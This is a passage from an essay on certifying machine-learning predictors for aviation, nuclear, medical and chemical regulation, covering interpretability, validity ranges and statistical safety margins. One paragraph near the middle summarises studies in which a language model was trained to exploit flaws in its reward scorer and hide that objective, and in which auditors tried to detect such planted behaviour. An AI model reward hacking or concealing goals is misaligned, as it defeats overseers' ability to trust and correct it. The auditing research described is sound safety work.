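These arguments apply well to hospital records and most engineering formulas. They are weaker for images, where Rudin accepts that deep networks have greatly improved accuracy and that interpretability is harder to define. She maintains that developers can still build some forms of interpretability into image networks without losing accuracy. The braking-distance network is a different case because it replaced a physics model that its developers could already interpret.

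*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), a tutorial that Rudin co-wrote, turns the argument into a rule that nobody should use a black box for high-stakes decisions "unless absolutely necessary". The tutorial expresses doubt that it ever is. A regulator who thinks a black box is sometimes necessary could still ask the developer to build the best interpretable model possible and show how much less accurate it is than the black box.

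Pilots' organisations have taken a similar position. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes the European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents pilots in Europe, as calling black boxes "unsuitable" for aircraft, safety systems, air traffic control and maintenance. The ECA uses the term for systems whose inputs, processing and decisions people cannot understand or track. It objects because people must be able to scrutinise a system, investigate its failures and improve it. In a joint paper, the ECA and the international pilots' federation also insist that AI must support pilots and not replace them, so their members have a stake in the outcome (ECA & IFALPA, 2025).

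The ECA asks for the standard that applies to any other system on board. Conventional software meets that standard through tracing, but an examiner cannot inspect a pilot's reasoning as she can inspect code. She licenses him on his training, tests and experience instead. However, he can answer questions after an incident and apply general knowledge to situations that his training did not cover.

### What people mean by an explanation

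People who ask for an explanation may want any of three things. The first is the mechanism behind the phenomenon, such as how pneumonia kills or why vapour collects on a fuel rod. The second is how the model turns inputs into outputs in general. The third is why the model produced a particular output, such as a high score for one patient.

A developer can supply one kind of explanation without the others. Anyone with a calculator can follow a formula for critical heat flux, although nobody has a complete theory of the transition it predicts. Some of these formulas use the heated length of the rod, which is not a cause of the transition. The additive pneumonia model's computation is fully visible, and the contributions it adds together explain each score. But the model contains no information about intensive care. The doctors supplied that information, and they recognised the error only because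 they could compare the model's computation with what they knew about the disease.

Requiring a mechanism would exclude many formulas that regulators already accept. The nuclear framework requires only sensible reasons for a formula's inputs and form, and the OECD's principles for predicting chemical toxicity call for a mechanism only where possible.

### What EASA asks for, and for whom

EASA defines explainability as the ability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information on how an application produces its results. This covers the model's computation and individual outputs, but not the mechanism behind the phenomenon it predicts. The information the developer has to provide depends on who needs it.

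| Recipient | What the developer should provide | When |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers and certifiers | An account of the model, reasons for single outputs, or both, depending on their needs | During development and approval |
| Accident investigators | Records from which they can reconstruct the inputs, outputs and interactions with the crew | After the event |
| Crew or controllers whose work the system does not change (Level 1A) | Nothing beyond the existing rules for displays | Not applicable |
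| Crew or controllers who decide with its help, work with it or can override it (Levels 1B to 3A) | Reasons for outputs that matter to their task | Before, during or after the action, depending on the situation |
| Nobody, because the system works alone (Level 3B) | No explanation during operation | Not applicable |

A system that can lower the landing gear should tell the crew before doing so, because lowering the gear changes how the aircraft flies. EASA sees no benefit in giving the crew an explanation during an emergency, but they can have it afterwards. A crew that receives a runway warning just before touchdown has no time to read why the network estimated a long stopping distance, so the network's safety has to be established beforehand.

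In effect, EASA wants engineers and certifiers to use explanations to find faults. The explanations should strengthen the link between inputs and outputs, reveal remaining bias and help show that the model has no unintended behaviour. The agency suggests methods for image networks, including saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the output. It also requires the developer to ensure that explanations given to crew are valid, but it proposes no way of showing this.

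Under EASA's approach, an unexplained predictor could still gain approval, but its developer would have to add more safeguards. EASA expects in its guidance that developers will not always be able to explain a predictor well enough, and it allows them to cover the remaining risk by monitoring the outputs and switching to a conventional backup. More recently, EASA wrote that the level of explanation should be "fit for the safety and operational context".

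### Trusting what nobody can explain

London points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that medicine has long used treatments that nobody could explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder although its mechanism is still uncertain. They trust these drugs because of evidence that patients who take them do better.

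Convincing explanations have also led to harm. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are associated with sudden death, so in the 1980s doctors gave heart attack patients drugs that suppressed these heartbeats. A later trial found that more than twice as many patients died on two of these drugs as on a placebo.

However, the evidence for drugs differs in kind from a test on held-out records. In a drug trial, researchers give the treatment to randomly chosen patients and compare their results with those of the other patients, so they observe what happens when doctors act. A similar trial of the pneumonia network would have assigned some patients to a group whose doctors followed its advice. With enough asthmatic patients in the trial, researchers would have discovered the error from the patients' deaths at home. London's comparison therefore supports certifying an unexplained predictor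 after a trial of its use, which the range-and-margin procedure does not require.

Durán and Jongsma argue in *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* (2021) that people can justifiably trust a process that reliably produces correct results, even if they can't follow it. They list several grounds for judging a process reliable: testing it, checking that its results are robust, its record of successes and failures, and expert knowledge. A new predictor has no such record, so its reliability must be judged mostly on the other three grounds. Relying on expert knowledge partly meets the strict view's requirement, because an expert who judges whether outputs are plausible uses her understanding of the phenomenon. Durán and Jongsma add that a doctor can't determine what she ought to do from a reliable output alone.

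Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam criticize the explanations themselves in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021). A saliency map may highlight part of a lung, but it does not show whether the network responded to signs of disease there or to something irrelevant. Doctors tend to assume the network responded to whatever they would have looked for. Rudin gives a similar example, in which the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost the same on a picture of a dog. Both sides distrust explanations added to a black box afterwards. Rudin concludes that developers should build models that need no such explanations, whereas Ghassemi and colleagues conclude that regulators should rely on thorough testing.

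A readable model can also make its errors harder to notice. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices with the help of a model. Those who could see its formula predicted its outputs better but were worse at noticing when it made a large error, apparently because they had too much information to take in. Doctors who inspect a model before use, as in the pneumonia case, have more time than people who must judge one output after another.

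### Which faults an explanation can find

The dispute becomes easier to judge if we ask what an explanation can find that held-out data from many different sources cannot.

| Fault | Test on data from varied sources | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The predictor relies on a marking that only one hospital puts on its X-rays | Error rises at other hospitals | May identify the marking |
| All hospitals give asthmatic patients extra care | No sign of a problem | Visible in a readable model, if the reader knows medicine |
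| The predictor gives impossible values where nobody has data | No sign of a problem | Visible when an engineer plots the outputs |
| Every source makes the same labelling mistake | No sign of a problem | Usually no sign of a problem |
| A worn camera, which is not an input, degrades the images | Error rises if the data include such cameras | Usually no sign of a problem |

Testing on varied data can reveal that a predictor relies on the hospital marking, even without an explanation of how the predictor works. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for Radiographic COVID-19 Detection Selects Shortcuts over Signal*, studied networks that appeared to recognise COVID-19 on chest X-rays. On held-out images from the original sources, the networks ranked a patient with the disease above one without it more than 99% of the time. On images from other hospitals, this fell below 80%, which showed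 that something was wrong. Explanation methods then helped to find the cause. They suggested that the networks were using cues such as text markers near the edge of the image, and the team confirmed this by editing images.

Explanations have a distinct use in the second and third rows. A doctor can spot the asthma error by reading a curve before any patient is put at risk, whereas a randomised trial could reveal it only afterwards. Similarly, plotting the straight line fitted to stopping distances shows that it gives negative values at low speeds, where nobody took measurements.

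In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether several methods for explaining black boxes can find such faults. They planted shortcuts in training images, such as a text tag, a stripe or a blurred background, and confirmed that the networks relied on them. The explanation methods were ineffective when the user did not know in advance what to look for, especially if the shortcut was hard to see, like the blur. Some methods also indicated shortcuts that the network did not use.

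More recent experiments have mostly used language models. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tests a method that re-expresses a network's internal values as a long list of features that people may be able to name. It reports that sparse autoencoders could reveal misleading patterns and poor labels in data, but that simpler methods did about as well. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's internal values and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only question the model, did not. The result doesn't separate the benefit of examining the internal values from that of reading the data, and four teams are too few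 to estimate a success rate.

*AuditBench* (2026) used a larger sample of 56 language models, each with one of 14 kinds of planted behaviour. An automated investigator did best with tools that only queried the model, though tools for inspecting its internals sometimes helped. None of these three experiments involved a predictor with a few physical inputs, where planted faults might be easier to find.

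A certifier would need to know both how many faults a method finds and how often it raises a false alarm. Suppose 10 out of 100 predictors contain a shortcut, and a method detects 80% of them but also flags 20% of the sound ones. It flags 26 predictors, of which 8 have a shortcut, and clears 74, of which 2 have one. Rejecting every flagged predictor would also reject 18 sound ones. A certifier would do better to test each suspected shortcut directly, as DeGrave and colleagues did when they edited the images. A cleared predictor has about a 3% chance of containing a shortcut, down from 10%, which is useful but still far above the failure rates that aviation allows.

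### Adding known trends to the certificate

A developer can often partly explain a predictor even if the rest of it remains a black box. Rudin describes a spectrum from fully transparent models to lightly constrained ones, such as a model whose output must rise when a certain input rises. A range-and-margin certificate can easily include such a constraint.

Braking distance should rise with speed if all else stays the same. An engineer can check this trend, as nuclear reviewers do, or build it into the network. If every weight between the speed input and the output is zero or positive, and the network's other operations never turn an increase into a decrease, the estimated distance cannot fall as speed rises, even for inputs she never tested.

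The same knowledge limits the error between measurements. In the earlier example, the aircraft needed 900 metres to stop from 60 metres per second and about 1,056 metres from 65. If distance rises with speed, stopping from 62 must take between 900 and 1,056 metres. Using the upper value is always safe in that range, even if the distance jumps suddenly, but it may overestimate the distance by up to 156 metres. The margin on the fitted line was only 12.5 metres, but that is enough only if the curve is smooth.

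Known trends are less useful for extending the range. Above 70 metres per second, the engineer knows only that the aircraft needs at least 1,225 metres, but safety requires an upper limit on that distance.

A constraint can also make a predictor look worse in testing. If a developer requires that asthma never lower the estimated risk, the estimate for asthmatic patients in the illustration rises from 6% to at least 11%. The death rate in the held-out records is still 6%, so the measured error increases, and a certifier who compared only errors would choose the more dangerous version. Even 11% is well below the 20% of these patients who would die if treated at home. The constraint moves the estimate closer to that figure, but measuring the remaining error would require data on patients treated at home.

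## Can a validity range be stated?

Regulators of chemicals already ask for a stated validity range, and they insist on it more firmly than on an explanation. They often have to judge substances that nobody has tested for toxicity, and they may accept an estimate from a model that predicts a chemical's effects from its structure. In November 2004, the member countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) agreed on the information that should accompany such a model. OECD's *Principles for the Validation, for Regulatory Purposes, of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship Models* (2004) list five items:

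1. A defined endpoint, meaning the exact effect that the model predicts.
2. An unambiguous algorithm.
3. A defined domain of applicability, which is the chemical field's name for a validity range.
4. Suitable measures of how well the model fits its training data and predicts new cases.
5. A mechanistic interpretation, "if possible".

The notes to the principles explain the difference in wording. Every model of this kind simplifies, so it can be reliable only for certain types of chemical, which the developer has to define. But scientists cannot always identify a mechanism, and the OECD did not intend to reject models that lack one. It wanted developers to consider whether a mechanism might connect the inputs to the effect, and to document what they found.

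This supports the view that range and margin suffice, but OECD (2007) was less favourable to black boxes in its guidance on applying the principles. It warned that a neural network's algorithm may be ambiguous, in which case users have to rely on validation to tell whether the model works. It added that regulators are less likely to accept a model whose estimates nobody can explain, even if it is accurate.

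The guidance illustrates a validity range with alcohols. Suppose a modeller finds that the narcotic effects of ethanol, propanol, butanol, hexanol and heptanol follow a straight line when plotted against molecular weight. She can use the line for pentanol, which falls between butanol and hexanol in weight. Methanol is lighter than all five and octanol is heavier, so both are outside the range. This caution is justified because a trend can fail for larger molecules. The toxicity of aldehydes, for example, follows a simple trend only up to ten carbon atoms, beyond which they act by a different mechanism.

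A chemical can also lie within all the limits and still behave unexpectedly. Adding a halogen atom, such as chlorine, to a simple hydrocarbon chain does not change how it harms aquatic life, and simple esters cause harm in the same way. But an ester with a halogen atom in one particular position is far more toxic, because that arrangement reacts with large molecules in the organism. A developer who checked only that her training data contained halogens and esters would accept this chemical even if the combination was untested, as with the nuclear box.

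Under OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023), regulators therefore assess single predictions as well as models. The assessor checks that the inputs are correct, that the chemical lies inside the range, that the prediction is reliable and that the result suits the regulatory purpose. She normally disregards a prediction for a chemical outside the range, but may make an exception if, for instance, a laboratory test is technically impossible and the regulator still needs a number. For chemicals near the boundary, the decision depends on further evidence, such as how well the model has predicted similar chemicals. The second edition (2024) added a standard format for reporting results that combine several predictions.

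The framework applies to any modelling technique. It does not prescribe how to define the range, because several methods are valid. These methods can give very different answers for the same chemical.

### How to draw the boundary

The simplest method is the box that nuclear engineers use. The convex hull is tighter. With two inputs, it is the shape of a rubber band stretched around all the training points. In general, a new point *x* lies in the hull if it is a weighted average of the training points:

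*x* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ, where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1

Neither the box nor the hull excludes a gap in the middle of the data.

Leverage measures how far a point lies from the centre of the training data, allowing for inputs that tend to rise and fall together. For a model with one input, it is

*h* = 1/*n* + (*x* − *m*)² / Σ(*x*ᵢ − *m*)²

where *m* is the mean of the *n* training points. With more inputs, the formula becomes *h* = *x*ᵀ(*X*ᵀ*X*)⁻¹*x*, where *x* lists the new point's inputs after a 1, and each row of *X* does the same for a training point. The average leverage of the training points is *p*/*n*, where *p* is the number of inputs plus one. Developers generally set the limit at three times this average, 3*p*/*n*. The OECD's guidance gives the example of a one-input model of toxicity to fish, fitted to 86 chemicals, for which the limit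 is 6/86, or about 0.07. Six of the training chemicals exceeded it, as did two of the eight chemicals used for testing.

Another method is to measure the distance from the new point to its nearest neighbour in the training data and accept the point if the distance is small enough. The developer has to put the inputs on comparable scales first. Otherwise, recording a weight in grams instead of kilograms would change which points count as close.

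Density methods consider all the training points together. Each one contributes an amount that fades with its distance *d*ᵢ from the new point:

density = Σ exp(−*d*ᵢ² / 2*s*²)

Here *s* determines how quickly the contribution fades, and the developer accepts the point if the total is high enough. The OECD's 2007 guidance calls density methods the most advanced in use. They can detect gaps inside the data, but fewer chemicals fall within the range they define.

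To see how the methods differ, suppose a model has two inputs on comparable scales, a molecule's size and its tendency to dissolve in fat. The developer has data on ten chemicals. Five are small and dissolve poorly in fat. They lie at (2, 2) and at the four points one unit left, right, up and down from there. The other five are large and dissolve well in fat, and form the same pattern around (8, 8).

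The leverage limit is 3 × 3/10, or 0.9. Each training chemical is 1 unit from its nearest neighbour, so she uses 1 as the distance limit. For density, she sets *s* to 1 and uses as the limit the lowest density any training chemical gets from the other nine, which is 1.48.

| New chemical | Box | Hull | Leverage | Nearest neighbour | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 5), midway between the groups | Inside | Inside | Inside (0.10) | Outside (3.6) | Outside (below 0.01) |
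| (2, 8), small but dissolves well in fat | Inside | Outside | Outside (4.6) | Outside (5.0) | Outside (below 0.01) |
| (9.2, 8), slightly larger than any tested | Outside | Outside | Inside (0.42) | Inside (0.2) | Inside (2.15) |
| (11, 11), much larger than any tested | Outside | Outside | Inside (0.49) | Outside (3.6) | Outside (below 0.01) |

The chemical midway between the two groups has the lowest possible leverage because it lies exactly at the centre of the data, even though there are no data there. Leverage works best when the data form a single cloud rather than two separate groups. The chemical at (11, 11) also passes the leverage check, because the training data stretch so far along the diagonal that the point does not seem unusual.

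The hull covers only 22% of the box's area but still includes the gap. The nearest-neighbour and density methods agree on all four chemicals, but they can differ near an isolated training chemical, where a new chemical has a close neighbour but lies in a sparse region.

Geometry alone can't show which method is right. The model may work well at (5, 5) if toxicity changes smoothly between the two groups, but it may fail there if molecules start to act by a different mechanism at about that size. The developer needs either knowledge of the chemistry or measurements that fill the gap.

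### Whether errors are larger outside the range

A boundary is useful only if predictions are better inside it than outside. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, compared the hull with distance on networks that classify handwritten digits and small photographs. Each network computes 128 numbers just before its final answer, and he trained a second network to compress these to 16. About half of the test images then lay inside the hull of the training images, so he could compare them with those outside.

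Whether an image lay inside the hull did not reliably predict whether the network classified it correctly. Distance to the nearest training image was a better predictor. The network was more likely to misclassify images that were inside the hull but far from any training image, and it usually classified images correctly when they were just outside the hull but close to a training image. One type of network, which performed poorly on the photographs, did not follow this pattern under some measures of distance.

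A larger change in the inputs can reduce accuracy more. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) describes a network that was trained on handwritten digits and then tested on printed ones. It recognised seven of the ten digits fairly well but did poorly on 6, 7 and 9. A validity range defined as "images of digits" would have included all ten printed digits, even the three it recognised poorly.

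Accuracy tends to fall gradually with distance from the training data, so a wider limit covers more cases but allows more errors. Suppose 60% of new cases lie within 1 unit of the training data, 30% lie between 1 and 2 units away, and 10% lie farther out, and the model is wrong in 2%, 5% and 15% of these cases respectively. A limit of 1 unit gives an error rate of 2% but leaves 40% of cases without a prediction. A limit of 2 units gives an error rate of 3% and leaves out only 10%. The OECD's 2007 guidance describes the same trade-off and leaves the choice to the user, who knows how much error is acceptable for the decision.

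### Impurities in medicines

Medicines usually contain traces of chemicals left over from manufacturing, and some of these impurities might damage DNA and cause cancer. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators and manufacturers agree on common standards, covers them in its guideline M7. If nobody has tested an impurity, the guideline recommends using two different kinds of model to predict the result of a standard test for mutations in bacteria. One applies experts' rules about which chemical groups react with DNA, and the other is a statistical model fitted to past test results.

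If neither model finds a warning sign, the manufacturer may conclude that the impurity does not cause mutations and treat it as an ordinary impurity. If either does, the manufacturer can test the impurity in the laboratory or keep its amount below a strict limit. An expert with good grounds may overrule a prediction in either direction.

If the impurity lies outside the range of one of the models, the missing prediction does not count as negative, so an expert has to examine the chemical further. She might compare it with similar chemicals that laboratories have tested, look for groups that could react with DNA, or run another model of the same kind that covers the chemical. ICH's *M7(R2) Q&As* (2022), which accompany the guideline, cite a published procedure for such cases.

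According to Lhasa Limited, which sells such models, the US Food and Drug Administration runs two statistical models to improve the chance that at least one gives a valid prediction. If each model fails to cover 10% of impurities and the gaps are unrelated, 1% would fall outside both. The true share is probably higher, because models fitted to the same published tests tend to have the same gaps.

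The rule-based model has a less obvious problem with its range, because finding no warning sign can mean either that the chemical is harmless or that the experts never wrote a rule for that kind of structure. The OECD therefore advises particular care with negative predictions from such models if the chemical contains a fragment outside the model's range. A second model of a different kind offers some protection if its range covers the fragment.

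M7 shows that a regulator can rely on an imperfect stated range. This works partly because a manufacturer has time to consult an expert or order a test when a chemical falls outside the range. It also works because chemists can describe a molecule, unlike a camera image, by a manageable number of properties and fragments.

### Predictors with thousands of inputs

In the nuclear example, which had six inputs, the ball filled about 8% of its box. With ten inputs it would fill 0.25%, and with 100, the number of pixels in a greyscale image of only 10 by 10, about 2 parts in 10⁷⁰. A box drawn around image data would therefore consist almost entirely of regions without data.

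The hull has the opposite problem. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, defined interpolation as prediction inside the convex hull of the training data and extrapolation as prediction outside it. They argued that with more than about 100 inputs, a new case almost never lies inside the hull. They cite a theorem about points spread evenly through a ball in *d* dimensions. When *d* is large, the hull of *N* points will almost certainly contain a new point if

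*N* > 2^(*d*/2) / *d*

and almost certainly not if *N* is smaller. At 100 dimensions, the formula gives about 11 trillion points. It is exact only in the limit, so this is a rough guide, but no data set for a safety-critical predictor comes near it.

Real images are not spread evenly through a ball, so the team also measured the share of test images that lay inside the hull of the training images. This share fell towards zero as they included more pixels, well before they reached the full image. They then tried using 10, 20 or 30 features chosen at random from the 512 that a trained network computes from an image.

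| Features used | Handwritten digits inside the hull | Small photographs inside the hull | Larger photographs inside the hull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 92% | 90% |
| 20 | 52% | 21% | 26% |
| 30 | 14% | 0% | 1% |

Balestriero and his colleagues pointed out that image networks are often accurate even though they almost always extrapolate. They concluded that being inside the convex hull of the training data is not what makes a prediction good.

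This result rules out the hull as a validity range for images, because it would exclude nearly every image the predictor will receive. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) had already called computing the hull "ultimately useless" when there are more input variables than data points. *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2024) traces the hull's use as a validity range for neural networks to 1994. It says the hull may be too conservative when there are many input variables, and describes an enlarged version that includes points slightly outside the hull. The developer then has to decide how much to enlarge it, which brings back the problem of choosing a distance.

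### The objection that images vary in only a few ways

Critics reply that counting pixels exaggerates the difficulty. Most combinations of pixel values look like static, and only a tiny fraction look like photographs of runways. If a few quantities, such as the camera's position and the light, determine most of an image, then a new image may lie between known ones in those quantities even if it lies outside their hull in pixel space.

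Points on a circle show how both claims can be true. Suppose 12 training points are placed like the hours on a clock face, and a new point lies on the circle halfway between 1 and 2. Each point is fixed by its angle, and the new point's angle lies between two known ones. But the new point is outside the hull, the 12-sided shape that joins the hours, by about 3% of the radius. With 360 evenly spaced training points, a new point midway between two of them would be outside by only 0.004% of the radius. Adding more points in this way never brings the new point into the hull, but its neighbours get closer to it and so become more useful for predicting its value.

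Balestriero and colleagues anticipated this reply. They generated data along a curve, where a single number gives each point's position. As the curve bent through more dimensions, they still needed exponentially more points to keep new ones inside the hull. In their view, the dimension that matters is that of the smallest flat space containing all the data. For the circle, that dimension is two, even though one number is enough to locate a point on it.

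Bonnasse-Gahot accepted the geometry but disputed that it describes how networks work. He could compress the 128 numbers inside his networks to 8, and sometimes to 4, without noticeably worsening the classifications. In these smaller spaces, nearly all the test images lay inside the hull of the training images. The more accurate networks needed fewer dimensions.

Other measurements suggest that new images are not always close to the training data. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) reports that test photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, lay outside the convex hull of the training set by about 27% of its diameter. *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models* (2021) reports that the distance is also not negligible in a network's feature space. *A Model of Understanding in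 Deep Learning Systems* (2026) argues that both accounts are probably right, because the same prediction can be close to interpolation in the few quantities that matter and extrapolation in the raw inputs.

The objection helps explain why image networks work, but it doesn't give a certifier a range she can write down. The compressed coordinates have no names, so a pilot could not tell from them when to stop using the system. Another learned function has to compute them, and that function may make mistakes on unfamiliar images.

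Compression can also hide that an input is unusual. Balestriero and his colleagues tested this with the corners of a cube in 8 or more dimensions, each of which lies outside the hull of all the others. When they used eight popular methods to draw the corners in two dimensions, many corners appeared to lie among the others. A network that compresses images might likewise place a strange image among familiar ones.

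### Describing the scene instead of the pixels

Aviation developers avoid these difficulties by stating the range in terms of operating conditions. A range for a runway detector might specify the distance to the runway, the angle of descent, the weather and the light. The remedy Durand and colleagues proposed, using their detector only within 2 nautical miles, was one such limit.

Such a range is practical because a pilot can usually tell whether it is snowing, and a developer can plan flights to collect images in snow. Since there may be ten conditions instead of a million pixels, the developer can again use boxes, distances and densities, although even with ten conditions, most of a box contains no data. Werner and colleagues help developers find the conditions by grouping them under three headings adapted from those used for road vehicles: scenery, environment and moving objects.

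The conditions do not determine the image, so an input may satisfy every stated limit and still look unlike anything in the training data. For example, two photographs taken 1 nautical mile from a runway in clear daylight can differ in the runway's markings, the surrounding buildings and the dirt on the lens.

Suppose a detector misses every runway with fresh patches of dark tarmac, and that 1 runway in 200 has such patches. If the validity range doesn't restrict patches, the detector will fail in about 0.5% of cases at any distance and in any weather. The developer can't lower this rate by narrowing the limits on distance or weather. She would first have to discover that patches matter. The networks that appeared to recognise COVID-19 had the same kind of fault, since they relied on text at the edge of the X-ray, which nobody would think to list as an operating condition.

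Werner and colleagues write that a description of the conditions is complete only if it omits nothing relevant to safety. They also consider it infeasible to write one list of conditions for all uses in aviation. Experts can check a developer's list against their experience, but this won't reveal a missing condition that none of them has thought of.

The omission is most serious when a condition never varied in the data. *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024) calls estimating for a new value of such a condition hyperpolation, and distinguishes it from ordinary extrapolation. An engineer who has tested an aircraft's brakes at 50 to 70 metres per second and wants an estimate at 80 is extrapolating, but she can see how braking changes with speed. If all her tests were on dry runways and she wants an estimate for a wet one, her data don't show how wetness affects braking. Formally,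 the new point lies outside the smallest flat space (a line, plane or higher-dimensional equivalent) that contains all the data.

A developer can easily overlook such a condition, because a quantity that never changes in the data does not look like an input. Nuclear reviewers guard against this by requiring test grids identical to those in the reactor. For a camera network, a developer could similarly list everything that stayed the same during data collection, such as the make of camera, its mounting and the country, and limit use to those conditions too. This would be safer than leaving them out, but some of the limits would be needlessly strict, and the list would never be complete.

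### Deriving the conditions from recorded data

A range written as a table also cannot show how one condition limits another. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, propose deriving the range from records of past operation. The authors work at the German Aerospace Center, as do Werner and colleagues, and their method is a form of the density approach:

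1. Set aside some of the records for calibration, and remove near-duplicates from the rest.
2. Give each remaining record a bell-shaped score that equals 1 at the recorded conditions and fades with distance. The bell is wide where records lie close together and narrow where a record is isolated.
3. Combine the scores of all the records at any point of interest.
4. If there are records of conditions known to be outside the range, narrow the bells until the combined score at each of them is below a chosen ceiling.
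5. Use the records set aside in step 1 to choose the lowest score that counts as inside, so that the range wrongly excludes at most a chosen share of future cases, such as 10%.

If the individual scores at a point are *a*₁ to *a*ₙ, the combined score is

1 − (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂) … (1 − *a*ₙ)

Two nearby records that score 0.6 and 0.5 give a combined score of 0.8, so several moderately close records can together bring a point inside the range. The same records produce the same range in any order, so a certifier can reproduce the result.

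The team tested the method on collision-avoidance networks whose validity range was already known. In one test, they removed a region from the range and checked what share of the points in that region each method wrongly accepted. The convex hull accepted 55%. The new method accepted 4.2% when it had no examples from the region and 0.55% when it had some.

They also built ranges from 622,110 recorded states for the network that chooses vertical manoeuvres and 385,925 for the network that chooses horizontal ones. More than 99% of the points that the derived ranges accepted were inside the known range. But with the threshold set to exclude at most 10% of future cases, the derived ranges accepted only 59% of the test points inside the known vertical range and 46% of those inside the horizontal one.

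The 10% limit applies to future cases that resemble the records. Many of the test points lay in parts of the range that no recorded aircraft had visited, so the limit did not fail. An operator with such a certificate would have to use the fallback in rare but permitted conditions, and a collision-avoidance system may be needed most in rare encounters.

Having many inputs is again a problem. In a simulated test with five conditions and sparse data, the team compared the derived range with the true one at a fixed threshold. The two ranges shared at most 3% of their combined volume with the default width for the bells. With another width, the share reached 59%. The developer can correct the threshold with the calibration records, but in a real project she would have no true range to check the result against.

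Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that their method finds where operators have collected data, not where the predictor is safe. If the records include dangerous conditions that nobody has labelled as dangerous, the range includes them too. The team has not tested what happens when conditions in service differ from those in the records. They present the range as one piece of evidence for a safety case that still needs experts. Those experts also have to decide which conditions to record. If nobody recorded the state of the camera lens, the method can't set a limit on how dirty the lens can be, no matter how many flights it draws on.

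## What does a safety margin guarantee inside the range?

Even if a developer can state a range and a new case falls inside it, the predictor's output will contain some error, which the margin has to cover. Nuclear engineers often calculate the margin by assuming errors follow a normal distribution. The margin will be too small if large errors are more common than that distribution implies.

A developer can assume less about her predictor's errors if she accepts a larger margin. *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination* (Blatman, Delage and colleagues, 2017) compares several inequalities that need only the mean and standard deviation of a quantity. A developer who knows both for her predictor's errors could use one of these inequalities to set a margin that at most 5% of errors exceed.

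| What she assumes about the errors | Margin above the mean error |
|---|---|
| They follow a normal distribution | 1.6 standard deviations |
| The curve of their distribution flattens out towards large errors | 2.7 standard deviations |
| Their distribution has a single peak | 2.9 standard deviations |
| Nothing | 4.4 standard deviations |

In practice the mean and standard deviation are only estimates, which may be far off if there are few measurements. Blatman and colleagues often had about ten, so they recalculated the margin on many random resamples of the measurements and took a cautious value from the results.

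### The largest of 59 errors

Another method needs neither the mean nor the standard deviation. The statistician Samuel Wilks published it in 1941, and the German nuclear safety institute GRS introduced it to nuclear engineering in the early 1990s.

Let *q* be the value that 95% of the predictor's errors do not exceed. The developer measures *n* independent errors and uses the largest as her margin. This margin covers less than 95% of cases only if all *n* errors are below *q*. Each error has a 95% chance of being below *q*, so the chance that all of them are is 0.95ⁿ.

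0.95⁵⁸ = 0.051 and 0.95⁵⁹ = 0.048

If the margin is set to the largest of 59 independent errors, there is less than a 5% chance that it covers fewer than 95% of cases. This is called a 95/95 limit, and it holds whatever the shape of the error distribution. It is the rule of three for clean test records, with an error above the margin counted as a failure. Covering 99% of cases with the same confidence takes 299 errors, and covering 99.9% takes 2,995.

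The Airbus team also used the largest error as the margin for its braking-distance network. With 181,000 independent calibration cases, Wilks's formula would give a limit of about 1.1 failures in 10,000 at the team's confidence level. The team proved a limit of 4 in 10,000.

A developer with more data can use a smaller margin. The second-largest error is a 95/95 limit if she has at least 93 errors, and the third-largest is one if she has at least 124. With 92 errors she still has to use the largest, although it gives her 99% confidence, more than the 95% she needs. *Calibrated Bayesian Nonparametric Tolerance Intervals* (2026) calls this a major limitation, because the limits are often more extreme than necessary.

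*Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis* (2013) objects instead that repeating the analysis can produce a considerably different maximum. If the errors are normally distributed around zero, the largest of 59 will lie between about 1.65 and 3.1 standard deviations in 90% of repetitions. If their logarithms are normally distributed instead, with a standard deviation of 1, the corresponding range is 5 to 23 times the median error. Each result is a valid 95/95 limit in the sense that the procedure sets the limit too low in fewer than 5% of repetitions. But a developer who ran three sets of 59 tests and reported only the smallest maximum would have a 14% chance of reporting a margin that is too small.

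*Statistical considerations on safety analysis* points out that the formula also changes if a regulator limits more than one quantity. With two quantities, such as a temperature and a pressure, the developer needs 93 tests instead of 59 to cover both at once.

### Split conformal prediction

Machine-learning researchers usually set margins by split conformal prediction, which also ranks errors but gives a different guarantee. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, set out the procedure. For a 95% target, it has these steps:

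1. Train the predictor and then leave it unchanged.
2. Choose a score that is larger when the prediction is worse, such as the absolute difference between the prediction and the truth.
3. Calculate the score of each of the *n* calibration cases and sort the scores from smallest to largest.
4. Take the score whose rank is (*n* + 1) × 0.95, rounded up.
5. For each new case, report the prediction plus or minus that score.

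With 99 calibration cases, the rank is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the developer takes the 95th smallest score. If that score is 12 metres and the network predicts a stopping distance of 900 metres, she reports an interval from 888 to 912 metres.

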